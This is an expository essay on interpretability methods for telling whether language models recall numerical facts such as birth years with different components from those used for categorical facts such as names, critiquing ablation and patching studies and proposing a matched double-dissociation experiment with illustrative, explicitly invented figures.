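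An edit can change one association without affecting others that use the same components, so this apparent double dissociation between using a year and producing one may not mean that the two rely on different components. For example, changing a model's answer for the capital of France needn't change its answer for Japan. The current year is also an unusual fact, because it has no subject like Ronaldo and OLMo 2 learned to state it consistently only during fine-tuning. The result is a good reason not to assume that the same components both use and produce years, but it doesn't show how a model recalls a birth year.

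### Removing temporal heads on birth-year questions

Park and colleagues' ablation would be easy to repeat with birth years, and the result would help show what temporal heads do. If the heads only process a year given in the prompt, the model should still recall birth years without them, but if they handle dates more generally, it should get birth years wrong too.

| Prompt | If the heads only read a given year | If the heads handle dates in general |
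|---|---|---|
| "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls |
| "Cristiano Ronaldo was born in the year" | No change | Accuracy falls |
| "Cristiano Ronaldo was born in the city of" | No change | No change |

Llama 2 would be poorly suited to this test because it writes years one digit at a time. When it predicts the 8 in 1985, the text already contains "19", which a temporal head might respond to as part of a date. Llama 3 can write "198" as a single token, so its first token gives the decade before the text contains a partial year. Park and colleagues found two candidate temporal heads in Llama 3 8B, 18.15 and 23.26, although their method worked less well on that model.

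Reversing a fact would make the comparison closer. The correct completion of "In 2004, the president of South Korea was" is Roh Moo-hyun, and the correct completion of "Roh Moo-hyun became president of South Korea in the year" is 2003. Both depend on knowing when he was in office, but only the second has a year as its answer. The test would need facts that the model gets right in both directions.

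If birth years survived the ablation, that would not show that the model retrieves them by a separate mechanism, because birthplaces should survive it too, and both could depend on the same relation-sensitive heads.

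## What ablation tests show and what they must hold equal

To show that a model retrieves years and names with different components, an ablation experiment would need to find a double dissociation, where one set of components is needed mainly for years and another mainly for names. Neurologists reason the same way about brain damage. *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (2026) links damage in one group of brain regions to stroke patients' errors in the sounds of words, and damage in another group to their errors of meaning. If researchers had found only the link with sounds, it might just mean that producing the right sounds is the more fragile ability.

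### Harm to one task alone

Suppose one attention head adds 3 to the correct answer's logit for both capitals and birth years. With the head in place, "Paris" leads its closest rival by 5 as the capital of France, and "1902" leads "1903" by 2 as Karl Popper's birth year. Removing the head cuts these leads to 2 and −1. The model still gets the capital right but gets the birth year wrong, so the head looks specific to years even though it adds the same amount to both correct answers' logits.

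This table shows how a second ablation would reveal the problem. The figures are invented.

| Components removed | Years lost | Capitals lost |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared components, years harder** | | |
| Set found using years | 60% | 20% |
| Set found using capitals | 55% | 18% |
| **Separate components** | | |
| Set found using years | 60% | 5% |
| Set found using capitals | 5% | 40% |

Removing the set found using years harms years more in both cases. Only removing the set found using capitals tells the two cases apart.

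Two sets of attention heads found by separate searches can still overlap. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes searches for heads whose removal makes a model's answers resemble those of people with Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia, two language disorders. Over 13 pairs of searches, the sets had 517 heads in common, about three times the 165 expected by chance. If two sets contain $a$ and $b$ of a model's $N$ heads, the overlap expected by chance is $ab/N$. Two sets of 20 heads in a model with 784 would share about half a head on average by chance, so sharing even three would suggest common machinery.

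### Separating recall from retrieval in the prompt

Researchers have used ablation to separate recall from other abilities, with mixed success. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, looked for heads that find information in a long prompt when the question is worded differently from the text. For example, the text might be "Yuki lives beside the Eiffel Tower" and the question "Who lives in Paris?" They scored each head by how much it adds to the answer's logit from the relevant sentence, compared with the rest of the text.

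In Qwen3-8B, disabling the 50 highest-scoring heads reduced the model's score on this task from 0.401 to zero. Disabling random heads left it between 0.358 and 0.402. Gema and colleagues then tested the damaged model on questions that came with no text: which country a city belongs to, popular trivia, and simple arithmetic. To compare the damage, they defined a dissociation score for removing $k$ heads:

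$$DS(k) = \frac{R_0 - R(k)}{R_0} - \frac{P_0 - P(k)}{P_0}$$

Here $R$ is the score for retrieval from the prompt, $P$ is the average accuracy on the other three tasks, and the subscript 0 marks the undamaged model. If $R$ fell from 0.40 to 0.04 and $P$ from 0.90 to 0.81, the relative losses would be 90% and 10%, giving a score of 0.8. In six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, heads chosen by this method reached a higher peak score than those chosen by any of the three alternatives.

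This is only half of a double dissociation, because Gema and colleagues did not remove the heads that recall depends on. Difficulty could explain part of the gap, since the undamaged model scored only 0.401 on retrieval, while the recall questions were about cities and popular trivia. The same ablation also harmed literal copying in five of the six models, but less steeply, perhaps partly because copying is easier.

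Another weakness of the score $P$ is that it averages three tasks, so a model could lose one completely and $P$ would fall by only about a third. A score that averaged results for birth years and populations could similarly hide a loss confined to one of them.

Patching experiments also suggest that models recall facts from their weights differently from how they retrieve them from the prompt. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) tested two small Qwen models on facts given in the prompt, such as "My dog's name is Pepper". Patching the question's subject had no effect on the answer in any layer. Patching the position of the name "Pepper" switched the answer completely until the late layers. For facts stored in the weights, by contrast, patching the subject's tokens in the early layers usually switches the answer.

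Findings about copying therefore can't settle how a model recalls numbers, which limits what *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (Kadir, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) can show. In each of five models, the study found one to nine heads that help copy a website's domain name or IP address from a record in the prompt. It pooled the two kinds of question, so its results don't separate numerical fields from categorical ones. An IP address is also an identifier rather than a quantity, even though it contains digits.

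In a follow-up, Kadir and colleagues added an actual quantity to the record, the number of seconds other computers may store it. The same heads also carried this number, which suggests that they copy a field regardless of its type.

Their controls would be useful in a study of recall. In one, they kept the record but asked an unrelated question about it, and in another, they asked for the address without supplying a record. A classifier built from each model's 20 top-ranked heads was almost perfectly accurate on the main test, but it flagged every question without a record as retrieval because it was responding to the wording.

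### Separating recall from reasoning

In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) compared activations on recall and reasoning questions and identified components that seemed to specialise in one or the other. They report that disabling either set of components impaired performance on the corresponding type of question.

| Components disabled | Change in recall | Change in reasoning |
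|---|---|---|
| Recall components | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning components | −3% | −14% |
| Random components | −2% | −2% |

A study of years and names would need to find this pattern, but the evidence for it is weak. There were only 30 questions of each type, so a 15% drop is four or five questions, and a 2% drop is less than one, which is possible only as an average over several runs. Fartale and colleagues claim consistent results in three model families in their abstract, but they describe experiments on just one model, Qwen2.5-7B.

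The layers don't fit the paper's conclusion either, which places recall in early and middle layers and reasoning in deeper ones. The layers it lists as consistently specialised for reasoning are 1, 2 and 18, while those for recall range from 3 to 25. Recall accounts for 15 of the 28 layers, and zeroing them all would almost certainly have ruined both abilities, so the ablation must have targeted something smaller, which the paper doesn't specify.

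The recall and reasoning questions also differ in more than whether they require reasoning. In one recall question, the model must name the capital of France. In the reasoning counterpart, it is told that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, and must name the continent Paris is in. The second prompt contains the answer, so part of the result could be a division between recalling and copying.

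### Five relations learned together

Different questions can produce a gap between two kinds of fact even without an ablation. The best example is a model that Jang and colleagues taught five invented relations together. They wrote all the facts to be tested as statements, such as "The capital of X is Y." One version of the model had already seen other facts only as statements, while another had seen them in five forms, including questions and commands.

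The table gives the share of facts each version produced exactly. The list request has the form "- Capital of X:", which neither version had seen in training.

| Relation | 410M model, statements only | 410M model, five forms | 410M model, statements only, request ends in "is" | 1.4B model, statements only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 0.344 | 0.982 | 0.987 | 0.685 |
| Population | 0.038 | 0.991 | 0.960 | 0.248 |
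| Currency | 0.004 | 0.989 | 0.730 | 0.256 |
| Capital | 0.002 | 0.970 | 0.814 | 0.119 |
| Founder | 0.001 | 0.989 | 0.862 | 0.089 |

The gap in the first column is specific to years and doesn't extend to numbers in general, since populations did nearly as badly as names. In the larger model, populations scored about the same as currencies. The birth years came from a range of 1,100 years, so luck can't explain their score.

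Jang and colleagues suggest that years come more readily after a colon. This is plausible because the models had already learned from ordinary text, where lines like "Born: 1902" are common, but the researchers didn't test it directly. The other columns support an explanation based on wording. Models that had seen several request forms showed almost no gap, even though the training on the tested facts was identical. Ending the list request in "is" instead of a colon also restored most of the answers.

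With the "is" ending, the two numerical relations had the highest scores of the five. This could be a small sign of a real difference, but a random ordering would also put those two on top one time in ten.

Another of their experiments comes close to patching between requests for numbers and names. In a model trained on capitals, they copied the activation at the end of "The population of X is" into the end of "- Capital of X:". At layer 4, this raised accuracy on capitals from zero to 0.928, compared with 0.946 for an activation from a currency prompt and 0.963 for one from the correct capital prompt. The activation from a number request therefore worked almost as well as one from a name request. However, this model had learned no populations, and layer 4 of 24 may be too early for the choice of relation to have affected the activation at the final position.

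### Where an edit works is not where a fact is stored

Changing an activation can restore an answer, and changing weights can replace one. But a successful edit doesn't prove where the model stores the fact, so it isn't a reason to skip ablation. Hase and colleagues found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) that they could change a fact by editing weights in a different place from where causal tracing had located it.

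Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a term favouring "Rome" can outweigh "Paris" whichever layer adds it, as long as later layers preserve it. The edit overrides the original source of "Paris" without removing it. Redundancy, which Hochman and colleagues found for most facts, gives an edit even more places to succeed.

Hase and colleagues point out that a successful edit doesn't show that the chosen component was necessary for the change or the best place to make it. It also doesn't show that edits work better where the localisation evidence is stronger. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* proposes a stricter test, which is to find the best possible intervention at a location before interpreting an edit there. Without such a comparison, changing Popper's birth year but not his birthplace shows only that the edit was specific.

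The two kinds of evidence diverged widely in the network experiments. In Qwen3.5-4B, Kadir and colleagues took the selected heads' outputs from a prompt that asked for an address or domain name and inserted them into one that asked for the website's category. This raised the log-probability of the address or domain name by 9.35, which multiplies its probability by more than 10,000. When the model was supposed to give the address or domain name, replacing the same heads' outputs lowered that answer's log-probability by only 0.10, which reduces its probability by about a tenth. The heads could therefore push the model strongly towards an answer that it could give almost as well without them. This is partly because a model that is almost certain of an answer can lose much of its support for it before the probability falls noticeably.

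### Six ways to produce a false gap

A fair ablation test of years and names would have to rule out several ordinary explanations for a difference.

Token count is the most mechanical factor to hold equal. Suppose an ablation leaves the model with an 80% chance of getting each token right. The model would still produce a one-token name 80% of the time, but a year split into four digits only 41% of the time. Jang and colleagues avoided this problem by using only years that are single tokens. They also repeated their experiment on capitals with two-token names, many of which had the same first token, and got nearly the same results.

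Answer range and the chance of a correct guess are closely linked. A damaged model that still knows it should name a language can score well by always saying "English", but a model that knows only that it should give a year will rarely be right. If $g$ is the accuracy of the best such guess, a standard correction is

$$A' = \frac{A - g}{1 - g}$$

Suppose an ablation reduces accuracy from 90% to 40% for both native languages and birth years, and that guessing would score 30% for languages and 1% for years. After correcting for guessing, accuracy falls from 86% to 14% for languages and from 90% to 39% for years. The ablation therefore damaged languages much more, although the raw scores were identical. This correction doesn't make the relations equally difficult, so it is better to choose relations with similar answer ranges as well.

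How often a model sees a fact in training affects how firmly it learns it. Experimenters can control this frequency completely by using invented facts; Jang and colleagues showed the model each target fact about eleven times. With real facts, an experimenter could partly control for frequency by comparing the birth years and birthplaces of the same people. But a biography may repeat the birthplace more often than the year, so the frequencies may still differ.

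The form of a prompt can greatly affect accuracy. Jang and colleagues tried 16 requests for capitals on the model version trained only on statements. Average accuracy rose from 0.02 when only the last token matched the training sentence to 0.97 when the last four did. Prompts for years and names should therefore end in the same words, as in "The birth year of X is" and "The birthplace of X is". Adding 30 unrelated tokens at the start of the prompt made little difference.

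Near misses are easy to define for years but not for names. If an ablation changes 1902 to 1903 and Vienna to Salzburg, exact scoring counts both as wrong. Giving credit for any year within five of the correct one would make years look more robust, and cities have no obvious equivalent. The main comparison should therefore use exact-match accuracy and the log-probability of the correct answer. Error size is still worth reporting separately for years, because if a model kept the right decade and lost only the last digit, that would support the idea that it recalls a year in two parts.

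### A matched design

An experimenter could apply all of these controls by training a model on invented people, each with an answer for eight relations.

| | 10 possible answers | 200 possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Numerical** | Number of siblings, number of pets | Birth year, house number |
| **Categorical** | Native language, instrument played | Birthplace, employer |

Every answer would be a single token, drawn at random with equal probability, so guessing would score the same for numbers and names, either 10% or 0.5%. All the facts would appear equally often and in the same few request forms. Training would continue until the model answered almost perfectly on every relation. The experimenter would then keep only facts on which the right answer leads by a similar margin, so that ablation would not disrupt recall of years first just because they were harder.

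The search for components would use half of the people and four of the relations. Number of siblings and birth year would be used to find a numerical set of components, and native language and birthplace to find a categorical set of the same size. Patches that swap only the person miss any component that prepares the model to output a number, so the search would also need patches that swap the relation. Because facts often have more than one route through the model, the experimenter should remove each set as a whole, not one component at a time.

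Let $L_{num}(N)$ be the relative loss on numerical relations after removing the numerical set $N$, with similar notation for the categorical set $C$. Gema and colleagues' score then extends to both directions:

$$D_{num} = L_{num}(N) - L_{cat}(N), \qquad D_{cat} = L_{cat}(C) - L_{num}(C)$$

A double dissociation requires both scores to be clearly positive and larger than the scores for random sets of components from the same layers. In the first invented example above, where years are merely harder to retrieve, the scores would be 0.40 and −0.37. With separate components, they would be 0.55 and 0.35.

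Testing the four relations left out of the search would help distinguish the competing views. If removing the numerical set also harmed recall of house numbers and pets but spared instruments and employers, the model would have components for numbers in general. If it harmed only siblings and birth years, the components would be specific to those relations. If removing either set harmed all eight relations about equally, that would favour a shared pathway.

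Two further tests would guard against misreading the damage. One checks that the ablated model still predicts ordinary text. If it doesn't, the ablation has removed something the model needs for everything. The other checks that the model can still copy "1902" from a prompt. If it can't, the numerical set helps to write numbers and may have nothing to do with recalling them.

The main weakness of this design is that it makes birth years unnatural. Real birth years correlate with other facts about a person, which may be why models arrange them along a line. Random years lack these correlations, so a model might memorise them as arbitrary labels instead. Jang and colleagues also caution that learning facts from natural text may involve additional mechanisms. The experimenter should therefore repeat the ablations on real people whose birth years and birthplaces the same model had already learned,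 even though frequency and answer range would be harder to match.
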